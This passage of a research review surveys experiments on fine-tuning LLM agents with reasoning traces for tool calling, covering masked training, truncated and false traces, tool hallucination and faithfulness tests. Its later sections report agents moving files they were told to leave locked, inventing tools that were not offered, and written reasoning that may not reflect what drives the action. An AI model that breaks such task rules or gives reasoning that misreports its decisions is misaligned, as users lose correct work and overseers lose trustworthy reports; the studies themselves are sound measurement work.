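When Choi and colleagues replaced the model that answers the questions in DEDER with one about ten times larger, success in unseen settings rose from 46.5% to 52.5%, while success in seen settings stayed at about 82%. Enlarging the model that chooses the action had almost no effect in either setting. In this system, better reasoning helped mainly when the setting was new, which fits the pattern in AgentBank.

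The source of the training rationales mattered too. DEDER succeeded in 46.5% of unseen cases with rationales from PaLM, a very large model, and in 23.4% with rationales from the much weaker GPT2-large. AgentBank found no such difference between rationales from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those models can both explain a correct action, which GPT2-large often can't.

"Unseen" in this study means a different room, arrangement of objects or task. An agent can therefore succeed on an unseen task, such as finding an apple in a new kitchen, without having to work out what an unfamiliar tool does.

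### Seen and unseen tools, but no arm without reasoning

Two other studies report separate results for familiar and unfamiliar tools. Both train on reasoning in every relevant version, so neither can show what the reasoning adds.

*ToolVQA* (Yin, Lei and Liu, 2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-7B, which takes images and text, on 21,105 examples. The examples use ten tools, including text recognition, object detection and web search, and include a thought before each call. ChatGPT wrote these thoughts from the question, the answer and the completed sequence of calls, so they are post-hoc rationales.

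| Benchmark | Tools | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Seen | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| TallyQA | Seen | 60.1% | 64.3% |
| InfoSeek | Seen | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| GTA | Unseen | 12.12% | 33.29% |
| TEMPLAMA | Unseen | 3.06% | 21.43% |

The gains are much larger on the two benchmarks with unseen tools. The starting points suggest that this is because fine-tuning taught the model to write working tool calls, rather than because trace training is most useful when tools are new. On ToolVQA's own test, the original LLaVA made 9,684 tool calls, and every one produced an error. Call-only training might have fixed this too.

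The fine-tuned model was also much better at selecting tools than at solving problems. With images in its input, it chose the right tool 61.6% of the time on ToolVQA's test but answered only 18.8% of the questions correctly. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to select tools by memorising patterns, because only a limited number of tool sequences make sense, but that filling in the arguments requires understanding what earlier tools returned. In one typical error, the model left the essential word "age" out of a web search. If this explanation is right, the model learned which tool usually comes next without fully understanding the problem, even though it was trained on written thoughts.

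Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TInR*, take an unusual approach in which the model chooses tools without reading any descriptions. They add a special token to the model's vocabulary for each tool, then train the model in three phases:

1. It learns to match each tool's documentation to its token, to reproduce the documentation from the token, and to go directly from requests to calls.
2. It learns from correct reasoning traces written by a larger model.
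3. It practises with reinforcement learning.

At test time, the model first names the tools it wants. It then receives their documentation and fills in the arguments.

| Test | Exactly the right tools | Exactly the right calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the training requests | 85.95% | 74.05% |
| Tools absent from the training requests | 75.86% | 57.24% |
| BFCL, a different collection | 38.06% | 26.00% |

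An "unseen" tool here is one that no training request required. The model still appears to have memorised the tool's documentation in the first phase, since it would otherwise have no token for it. The test therefore does not cover tools outside the model's toolset. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need extra training when tools change substantially.

The researchers considered a version without the second phase but left it out, because models that had skipped the traces couldn't reason effectively in the required format. ToolGen, the closest competitor, doesn't provide that missing comparison, because it seems to have gone through the same training on reasoning. In one comparison, its scores on all five measures are identical to those of the new system without the documentation-reproduction exercise.

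When Xu and colleagues removed direct practice in turning requests into calls, the share of exactly correct calls across seen and unseen tools fell from 61.3% to 43.8%, even with the later reasoning phases. So direct imitation of calls can be useful preparation for trace training, at least when the model must first learn what a set of new tokens means.

### Reasoning without tool examples

*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether a model trained on reasoning alone can work out how to use its tools. It compares students that imitate a teacher's written reasoning with students that imitate its full runs as an agent, including thoughts, code and results. The agents could search Wikipedia and run Python.

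Kang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about how much $100 of Apple stock bought in 2010 would be worth by 2020. A student model trained only on reasoning has to recall the share prices and do the arithmetic itself, while an agent can look up the prices and calculate the result with code.

The students, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on questions from one factual and one mathematical dataset. They then answered new questions from those two datasets and six others. The agents did better overall than the students trained on reasoning alone, especially on the six unseen datasets. The 0.5-billion-parameter agent matched a reasoning-only student with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter agent beat one with 7 billion. Giving the reasoning-only students retrieved documents improved their results on factual questions but could worsen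 them in mathematics.

Both groups learned from written reasoning, so the experiment provides no evidence against call-only training. The agents also had tools during the test that the other students lacked, and they had trained with those same tools. The results support training an agent with the tools it will have.

The study also suggests that reasoning traces are more useful when they work out what a problem requires, and that a trace that only announces the next tool call adds little to the call itself. The teacher solved 79.2% of a set of mathematical problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning but only 69.2% as an agent. As an agent, it often began by announcing an action, such as calculating a sum, instead of first working out what the problem required, as it did in its ordinary reasoning. Kang and colleagues therefore began the teacher's agent runs with the first step of its ordinary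 reasoning, which further improved the students.

In *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), too, general practice in reasoning was no substitute for examples of tool use. Vollmer built the Metis-1.6 language models from scratch, and the larger one ranked second of 30 models in mathematics. But training on traces from mathematics, science and code left the score on version 4 of BFCL at 12.40%, while tool data raised it to 58.60%. Some of that increase may have come from learning the format of a tool call.

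## Experiments that mask, shorten or alter the reasoning in training data

Comparing data with and without reasoning traces can show whether traces help, but not which property of a trace matters. A trace gives reasons for choosing a tool, but it also gives the model more text to work with before the call and teaches it a style of writing. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the recorded actions and altering only the reasoning. Some of the experiments below involve tools or web pages, and others involve mathematics or question answering. None tests how altered traces affect the model's use of unfamiliar tools.

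### Traces in the text but outside the loss

Ouajdi and colleagues compared masked training with trace training on the same examples. They generated the data with a system called SyntheticAgentTraceQA, which first assembled chains of tools, such as one that identifies a company, one that retrieves its accounts and one that calculates growth. The system ran each chain and discarded it if any call failed. For each remaining chain, a language model then wrote a user request, reasoning and a reference answer, so the reasoning is a rationale written after the tools had been chosen.

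The tools covered finance, research projects, supply chains and music. The students were the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, each trained on 1,000 examples. The test was in-toolset, with 200 new tasks that used the same collections of tools. Every model in the table could reason before calling a tool.

| Model | Tasks with a final answer | Reference numbers correct | Tool-set F1 | Calls per task |
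|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before fine-tuning | 41.0% | 5.5% | 0.53 | 6.4 |
| 4B, masked training | 59.5% | 9.8% | 0.57 | 5.3 |
| 4B, trace training | 35.0% | 5.9% | 0.54 | 5.0 |
| 9B, before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 5.5 |
| 9B, masked training | 86.0% | 8.3% | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| 9B, trace training | 17.5% | 6.4% | 0.52 | 6.7 |

Masked training scored higher than trace training on answer completion, by 24.5 points for the smaller model and 68.5 points for the larger one. But their scores for tool selection, measured by tool-set F1, differed by only 0.03 and 0.05. Each F1 score has a standard error of 0.02, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.03 if the scores are independent. The 0.03 gap could therefore easily be chance, and the 0.05 gap is borderline. The experiment is strong evidence that trace training made these models less likely to complete an answer, but it only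 weakly supports the claim that they chose worse tools as a result.

The test's limit of eight turns probably explains much of the gap in completion for the 9B model, because an agent that calls a tool on every turn never gives an answer. After trace training, the 9B model left 82.5% of tasks unanswered. Assuming at most one call per turn, calling a tool on all eight turns of those tasks would alone add 6.6 calls to the model's average (0.825 × 8). Its actual average was 6.7, so most of these runs probably reached the limit while still calling tools. With more turns, many might have ended in an answer.

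The limit explains less of the gap for the 4B model, which made slightly fewer calls after trace training than after masked training. If all its unanswered tasks had involved eight calls, it would have averaged at least 5.2 calls, but it averaged 5.0, so some runs must have failed in another way. The model may have written calls inside its reasoning, where the test program ignored them. A student that copies rationales about tool calls might be prone to this, though the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

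Answer completion also overstates the masked models' usefulness. The 9B model answered about five times as many tasks after masked training as after trace training, but it got only slightly more of the reference numbers right (8.3% against 6.4%, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points), so many of the additional answers were probably wrong.

Ouajdi and colleagues suggest that trace training did badly because the traces were rationales written after the calls. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with traces written before the calls. They also had no call-only version of the data, so their results don't show whether removing the reasoning would have helped.

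### Traces that break off

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) altered the traces. They had a teacher model, Gemini 3 Pro, attempt 3,000 tasks on six websites, including a forum, an online shop and a code-hosting service. An automated judge approved 2,322 of the runs. The teacher wrote its reasoning before each action rather than afterwards.

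They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on several versions of these runs, with the same actions in each. They then tested the models on 381 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with the same websites but tasks written by people.

| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| First 500 characters of each block | 31.0% |
| First 250 characters of each block | 26.8% |
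| No fine-tuning | 31.0% |

A block of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters, so the limits of 500 and 250 characters kept roughly a half and a quarter of a typical block. Removing the reasoning reduced the number of tasks solved by 30, more than twice the standard error of the difference. Training on 250-character traces solved 26 fewer tasks than training with no reasoning, a difference of about two standard errors. The difference between no reasoning and 500 characters was only ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The evidence that shortened traces are worse than none therefore comes mostly from the 250-character version, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

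Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop mid-thought. The currency example shows how this could do harm. If a program cuts its trace in half, the trace ends with "The rate history covers past days, and". The remaining text mentions only a wrong tool, but the record continues with a call to `convert_currency`. The student still has to learn the right call without seeing the reason for it, as in call-only training. It also learns to write an unfinished comparison first, which might make it more likely to call the last tool it mentioned. Finally, it may stop completing its own reasoning, as it did before fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a version with equally short, complete traces would help.

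Du and colleagues gradually reduce how much of each trace the student learns to copy. To avoid arbitrary cuts, they always end the copied part between reasoning steps and keep the tool calls whole. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), training setups may also cut traces unintentionally by truncating those that exceed a length limit, typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Such truncation would usually remove the answer too, so its effects could differ from those of the cuts on WebArena, where every record kept its action.

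The WebArena result concerns familiar websites and familiar actions, mostly clicking and filling in fields. The student trained on complete traces also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on WorkArena, a benchmark of business software absent from training. But Lù and Reddy didn't test the other versions there, so it is unclear whether complete reasoning matters more on unfamiliar software.

### Keeping reasoning only where it is needed

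A fixed character limit removes useful and useless reasoning alike. Another option is to delete whole traces at steps where the model doesn't need them. Suppose the traveller wants to convert 250 euros and then find the cost of sending the money to Japan. If the first trace plans both calls, a new trace before the second call may add nothing.

*When Should Agents Think?* automates this choice with an algorithm called LoGiC. Starting at the second step of a recorded run, it deletes the reasoning and has the student model score the recorded action at that step and all later ones. The score ℓ of an action is the mean log probability of its tokens. If t is the step under examination, the deletion stands only if

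ℓ_j (before deletion) − ℓ_j (after deletion) ≤ 0.001, for every step j ≥ t

The typical probability of a token in any of these actions may therefore fall by at most about 0.1%. The algorithm then moves to the next step without restoring the traces it has already deleted. Because the student does the scoring, the remaining traces are those that this student appears to need.

The researchers applied LoGiC to successful runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the results. On four benchmarks, the LoGiC-trained model wrote 4.3% to 20.0% fewer reasoning tokens than a model trained on all the reasoning, and their success rates differed by no more than 1.88 points. The LoGiC-trained model skipped reasoning at 37% of steps in simulated science experiments, but at only 7% to 8% when it shopped or used apps, and at less than 2% when it searched for information.

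So a student can learn from records in which some steps have complete traces and others have none. The comparison doesn't establish that LoGiC picks the right steps, because it includes no version with the same number of traces deleted at random. It also doesn't establish that all the remaining reasoning was necessary, since the threshold is very strict.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, adds reasoning where it is missing. The team trained an agent to play video games with a keyboard and mouse, at intervals of only 50 to 100 milliseconds. More than 90% of the recorded actions repeat the one before, so a thought before every action would be wasteful. The team selected the steps that need reasoning as follows:

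1. The model predicts the human player's next action without reasoning.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the model writes a thought and tries again.
3. If the new prediction matches the player's action, the thought goes into the training data.

The filter ensures that a thought leads to the recorded action, which isn't guaranteed for an ordinary post-hoc rationale. But a thought that merely names the right key would also pass.

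The Seed team considers it almost impossible to reconstruct a player's thoughts accurately afterwards, so it also recorded players describing their thinking aloud. Some players stopped playing while they talked, so their records contained long passages of reasoning with no action. Even an honest account of someone's thinking can therefore be a poor guide to what to do next.

Selective reasoning may make a model worse at choosing tools it did not see in training. Both methods judge whether a model needs reasoning by how well it predicts the recorded action. If the model already knows when to call `convert_currency`, these methods would tend to leave out a trace that compares the tool descriptions. But the model may need practice with such comparisons to handle an unfamiliar tool like `fx_quote`. Neither study tests whether leaving out these traces hurts performance on new tools.

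### How the teacher reasons

Li and colleagues found that student models learned more mathematics from the traces of gpt-oss-120b than from those of DeepSeek-R1, even when both teachers reached the same answers. To find out why, they had a language model label each step of the traces. About 33% of R1's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. R1 also followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss.

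They then deleted 10% of the steps in each trace at random and retrained the students. Students trained on gpt-oss traces lost much more accuracy than those trained on R1 traces, which hardly changed and sometimes improved. This suggests that many of R1's steps were redundant. The type of cut may also help explain why shortening was so damaging in the web experiment, since a character limit always removes the end of a trace, where the decision is likely to be, while random deletion leaves most of the conclusion in place.

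Choosing better traces from the same teacher also helped. Li and colleagues ranked R1's traces by the number of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% after training on all the traces, 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps, and 56.2% after training on the half with the most. The two halves contain different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap. Discarding the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length wasn't the explanation.

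Developers should check what this word filter removes before applying it to tool data. Selecting a tool often requires considering an alternative, and a useful trace might include "Perhaps the rate history would work, but it covers only past days". This example gives a reason for rejecting the alternative, whereas the habit that seemed to hurt the mathematics students was raising options without settling them.

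Lù and Reddy found the largest effect of a teacher's reasoning on an agent. When they let Gemini 3 Pro think for longer while it produced the training data, the student's WebArena score fell from 41.5% to 24.4%, below the 31.0% it scored before fine-tuning. The teacher was only slightly less successful, completing 64% to 79% of tasks, depending on the website, compared with 69% to 85% when it thought less. It also produced nearly as many training steps.

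Although the teacher had more time to think, its visible traces weren't longer. Lù and Reddy suspect that more of its reasoning was hidden and that the traces only summarized it. The student would then have learned to state conclusions without seeing how the teacher reached them. But the teacher's actions may also have changed, and the researchers didn't train a student on the actions alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the large drop came from the reasoning.

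Lù and Reddy also found that a model can perform worse after training on data that is easier to copy, as happened with R1's traces. Training on data from Gemini 3 Flash gave a lower loss than training on data from Gemini 3 Pro, but produced much worse web agents.

### False and irrelevant traces

If students learn from the meaning of a trace, false traces should be much less useful than true ones. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) tested this by training transformers from scratch on problems that a formal solver can check. Some models learned from the correct steps for each problem, others from steps unrelated to the problem followed by the correct solution, and a third group from solutions alone.

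Models trained on correct steps did much better than models trained on solutions alone. But models trained on irrelevant steps did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and did better on problems unlike those in the training data. Even the models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports similar results for pretrained models. The researchers fine-tuned them to answer questions after working through steps that a program could check, such as classifying the question and finding the relevant information. They used one dataset with correct steps and another with incorrect steps, both with the same format and correct final answers.

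In the main comparison, both models gave better final answers after training on incorrect steps than on correct ones. On two other sets of questions, the final answers were about equally good after either kind of training. Training on correct steps improved the steps the models produced. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the structure of the traces but not their meaning. *Position* (2025), which describes the same line of work, adds that models trained on correct steps often reached correct answers through incorrect steps.

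These experiments are good evidence that better answers after trace training don't prove a model has learned to reason. The improvement could come from the extra working space or the regular format.

These results might also be reconciled with the web experiment if a trace's structure matters more than its truth. The shortened web traces, which were accurate but broken, should then do more harm than the false traces, which were complete and consistent. But completeness can't explain the gap between the students of R1 and those of gpt-oss, because both sets of traces were complete.

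False traces may also be more harmful to agents than to models that answer a single question. A question-answering model can ignore its false steps and work from the question, but an agent's reasoning stays in its context and can guide its next several actions, as the LoGiC study found. If the first trace contains a false plan, the agent may follow it for the rest of the task.

None of these experiments with false traces involved tool calls, but a similar test would be easy to build. A researcher could keep the traveller's request and its correct call, and put a trace written for a weather request between them. Other versions would have the original trace, meaningless filler of the same length, or no text in that position. If training on the weather trace helped the agent as much as training on the original when it later encountered `fx_quote`, the benefit couldn't depend on the original's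 reasons for choosing a tool.

### What the student could already do

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can hurt a model that already reasons about tools. Before Ouajdi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, turning on its reasoning raised the share of tasks with an answer from 25.0% to 53.5% and tool-set F1 from 0.46 to 0.53. Trace training then cut the share of tasks with an answer to 17.5% and left F1 almost unchanged at 0.52, while masked training improved both. Copying the rationales most likely displaced a more useful way of reasoning that the model already had.

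This may be why AgentBank's post-hoc rationales helped when these didn't, since older student models such as Llama-2 had less ability to lose. But the two studies also tested different things. Ouajdi and colleagues kept the rationales in both versions and varied only whether the model was trained to copy them.

Capable students can still benefit from good traces. Lù and Reddy, and separately Lee and colleagues, also used Qwen3.5-9B, with teachers that reasoned before they acted. Removing the traces made the agents in both studies considerably worse. Neither study tried masked training, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from copying the teacher and how much from letting the student continue to reason.

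The WebArena results also fit the suggestion that call-only training suppresses reasoning in a capable model. Training without traces raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by only 2.6 points, perhaps because the model learned better actions but lost some of its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this problem in small reasoning models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, and examines whether masking part of the training loss can prevent it.

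To avoid copying a weaker or unfamiliar style, the student can write the traces itself. Lù and Reddy propose keeping the teacher's correct actions but replacing its reasoning with the student's own, though they haven't tested this. *Game-TARS* does something similar, keeping the model's own thoughts only when they lead to the recorded action. But the student then has to reach the right action by itself before its reasoning enters the training data. This would exclude requests it can't yet handle, which may be the ones where it most needs a teacher's reasoning.

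## Whether the written reasoning decides which tool is called

In most of the comparisons so far, including Tool-N1's reward experiment, only the model trained to reason wrote reasoning during the test. Separating the effect of the training from the effect of writing the reasoning would require testing both models with and without reasoning. None of the tool-calling studies above reports all four results.

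### Training with thoughts, answering without them

*Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this, but all its tests are in mathematics. Wu, Cao and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which can reason in a separate block of text or skip it. They fine-tuned the models on 100,000 problems with full reasoning, then left the reasoning block empty at test time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they also tested a version trained on the same kind of data with the reasoning removed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For MATH-500, a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right.

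| Fine-tuning | Reasoning block at test | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Empty | 89.9 | 93.2 |
| Answers only | Empty | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Reasoning and answers | Empty | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| None | Used | 94.2 | 98.0 |

Training on the reasoning beat training on answers alone by 3.0 and 5.4 points, although neither model used the reasoning block in the test. Training on the reasoning also produced about 70% of the gain the original model got from switching its reasoning on. This is good evidence that training on traces can improve the weights themselves.

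However, a model with an empty reasoning block can still reason in its answer. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, training on reasoning lengthened the answers from 3,581 to 7,961 tokens. GSM8K is a cleaner test because the answers stayed about the same length, but at roughly 240 tokens they still had room for worked steps. A tool call has almost no room for such steps before the tool's name. It is unclear whether an agent trained on reasoning traces would choose better tools if it had to call them without writing any reasoning first.

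Writing reasoning can also help a model that has had no extra training, as it did when Ouajdi and colleagues switched on Qwen3.5-9B's thinking before fine-tuning. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added a "think" field to each tool's parameters, and the program removes this field before running the tool. Across seven models, this raised the average pass rate on ToolBench by 1.7 to 2.5 points. The baseline agents already wrote a thought before each action, so this gain was in addition to any from ordinary reasoning. Some of it may also come from the field's description, which the researchers refined using feedback from validation tasks.

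In the usual call format, the tool's name comes before its arguments. Reasoning in a "think" field can therefore improve the remaining arguments but cannot change which tool that call names. Wei and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to get better arguments, and a model acting as judge preferred the method's arguments in 69.6% of comparisons and those from standard calls in 18.2%.

### How much reasoning to write before a call

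*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) varied the length of the reasoning without fine-tuning. The test used 200 tasks from a part of BFCL that offers two to four functions for each request. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote its reasoning, a program cut it off at a fixed number of tokens, and the model then wrote the call. All figures are percentages of the 200 tasks.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct call | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Right function, wrong arguments | Unreadable call |
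|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |

Brief reasoning helped almost entirely by improving tool selection. With 32 tokens of reasoning, the model named the right function 96.0% of the time, up from 63.5% with none. In both cases, about a third of the calls to the right function had wrong arguments. After 512 tokens of reasoning, the model named the right function only 46.0% of the time, which random guessing among two to four functions could nearly match.

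Long reasoning rarely produced unreadable calls, so broken formatting doesn't explain the decline. The model more often chose the wrong function or invented one. For one weather request, it chose correctly after 32 tokens of reasoning, but after 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which wasn't on the list of available functions.

Two other models also did best with 32 tokens of reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.5% with no reasoning, 82.5% with 32 tokens and 18.0% with 256. Phi-3-mini scored 29.5%, 86.0% and 66.5% with the same amounts. In a finer test on 100 tasks, the smallest model did slightly better with 8 or 16 tokens than with 32.

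Another of Qi's experiments casts doubt on whether a short comparison of the functions is what fixes the choice. Its prompt ended in "Function:", so the model had to name a function before it could write any reasoning. Accuracy was again 64.0%, and the model never chose the wrong function from the list. If direct calls had failed for lack of reasoning, this prompt should have failed too. The way the prompt asked for direct calls was probably part of the problem.

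The Qwen models' accuracy may also have collapsed at long lengths simply because they finished with the request and drifted to other subjects, rather than because they reasoned badly. Both used every token they were allowed, up to 512, while Phi-3-mini often stopped early and its score fell much less. When Qi restricted the smallest model to the function names on the list, its accuracy after 256 tokens rose from 25.0% to 58.0% and it no longer chose the wrong function, so the information it needed was still available.

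These lengths are therefore a poor guide to how long traces in training data should be. Fine-tuning on complete traces also teaches a model where to stop, and Qi didn't test any models trained to reason.

### When no tool fits

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to call a tool when none is suitable. The tests used requests for 296 different tools, none of which was available. In one test, the request named the missing tool and the model had no tools. In the other, the model had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. A language model judged whether each response contained a tool hallucination, and the table gives the percentage that did.

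| Model | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8 | 50.7 |

The Qwen3-8B comparison is the cleanest because both rows use the same weights. Switching on reasoning produced about 61 more hallucinations among the 296 requests with an irrelevant tool, far more than chance would explain. The other differences for the two Qwen3 models are 4 to 12 requests and could easily be due to chance. The gap is larger in the comparison with the R1-trained model, but the two 7-billion-parameter models differ in much of their training, so the traces may not be the cause.

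Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tool tasks, once with a required thought before each call and once without, using the same data, reward and settings. When no tools were available, the hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 41.4% after training without thoughts and to 90.2% after training with them. The researchers conclude that reasoning causes the increase. But the model trained with thoughts also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28. If the training tasks rarely required anything other than a tool call, it may have just learned more thoroughly to respond to requests with tool calls.

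The tendency was hard to remove. An explicit instruction not to use missing tools only lowered the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but also reduced the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dang and colleagues, whose traces made Mistral-7B much better at recognising when not to call a function. The likely explanation is that their reasoning template required the model to check whether any function was relevant, and their data included requests that no function fitted. A trace that covers only which tool to use and how to fill in its arguments gives the model no practice in declining to call one.

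Ordinary tool benchmarks can fail to detect the problem. After the training with thoughts, the model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, even though it became far more likely to invent tools.

### What a probe can read before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on a call before it writes anything, its reasoning may only justify that decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether the model's internal state already indicates that it needs a tool. The tasks in its benchmark, When2Tool, range from easy (20 + 20) to practically impossible without a tool (arithmetic with numbers in the trillions). Other tasks involve looking up facts or tracing the steps of a program.

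They built their test, called a probe, as follows:

1. The model attempts each task without tools. If it fails, the task gets the label "tool needed", and otherwise "not needed".
2. The model reads the task with tools available. Before it writes anything, the researchers record its hidden state h, the numbers that its layers have computed at the last token of the input.
3. They fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), on 900 tasks. It weights those numbers by w, adds a constant b and uses the function σ to turn the result into a probability that the model needs a tool.
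4. They test the probe on 2,250 new tasks.

Across the six models, the probe labelled 85% to 89% of the new tasks correctly, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked less well. This prevented some unnecessary calls but also necessary ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described calls instead of making them.

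Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's response, which stated either that the model could manage without a tool or that it needed one. Across the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The effect of text written before a call can vary greatly between models. At the setting that most discouraged tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 293 calls, compared with 2,709 under the ordinary prompt, but the sentence had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which still made about 2,800.

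The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same 900 tasks. The examples contained a direct answer where the model had succeeded without tools, and a full run with tools where it had failed.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Tool calls before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% → 91.0% | 2,709 → 2,211 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% → 91.3% | 2,118 → 2,140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% → 81.7% | 3,708 → 3,777 |

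Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only the smallest model made noticeably fewer calls. When the data was increased to 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before. Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models to answer better but not to recognize when a tool is necessary. They didn't test why. One possible reason is that the first few tokens of a response largely determine whether it is a call or an answer, while most of the training loss comes from later tokens.

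The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. It may also detect signs of difficulty, such as large numbers, rather than an estimate of what the model can do. To check this, the researchers trained another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. In one comparison with a similar number of calls, it did somewhat worse (82.2% accuracy against 84.8%), but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the explanation. The original probe also predicts only whether the model needs a tool, not which one it will choose, so it can't show that the choice precedes the reasoning.

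### Changing the reasoning to see whether the action changes

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Reading a trace can't show whether it is faithful, because a convincing trace may have had no effect on the answer. The usual test is to alter the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and checked whether its final answer changed. If it did, the model was probably using the trace.

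Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran this kind of test on agents in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent manages a few files with commands such as `mv` (move) and `stat` (inspect). It must archive every unlocked log file and leave the locked ones alone. It occasionally receives a message that a file's lock has changed. The message doesn't include the new state, so the agent has to work it out from the history.

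Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with about 2% when the model reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning while keeping the history fixed. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's attempts broke the rule after each kind of text.

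| Text before the command | Attempts on a locked file |
|---|---|
| None | 48.8% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 46.6% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% |
| A correct table of every file's location and lock | 31.7% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% |

Extra text alone gave no clear benefit, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Valmeekam, by contrast, found that irrelevant traces can work as well as correct ones, but those models had been trained on irrelevant traces and could have learned to use them as working space. Even a correct table of the facts was much less useful than reasoning, because the model often moved files that the table listed as locked.

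In the most direct test, Mouseli and Moayedi made two copies of a history that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had the model reason about each copy, then swapped the reasoning. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked copy, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. It made the same move in 45 pairs when the file was unlocked, so the action depended almost entirely on the reasoning rather than the history. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, but swapping the reasoning had little effect on it when the lock had changed since the start.

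Editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning regardless of the facts given to support it. If the currency agent behaves similarly, replacing "today" with "last March" in "The user wants to know what 250 euros are worth in yen today" would not change which tool it calls, as long as the trace still ended by recommending `convert_currency`.

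So the reasoning does influence the action, but the model may be doing little more than copying a command that the trace already names. The swap doesn't show how the model arrived at the plan, or whether the reasons it wrote affected that plan. The experiment also used a fixed set of commands and existing models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on traces makes a model's choice among unfamiliar tools depend more on its reasoning.

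### Deleting earlier reasoning

An agent's past reasoning usually matters less than what it writes at the current step. In Mouseli and Moayedi's main test, keeping the earlier reasoning in the input reduced Qwen3-8B's rule violations by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Earlier reasoning goes out of date when the files change. But in episodes twice as long, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

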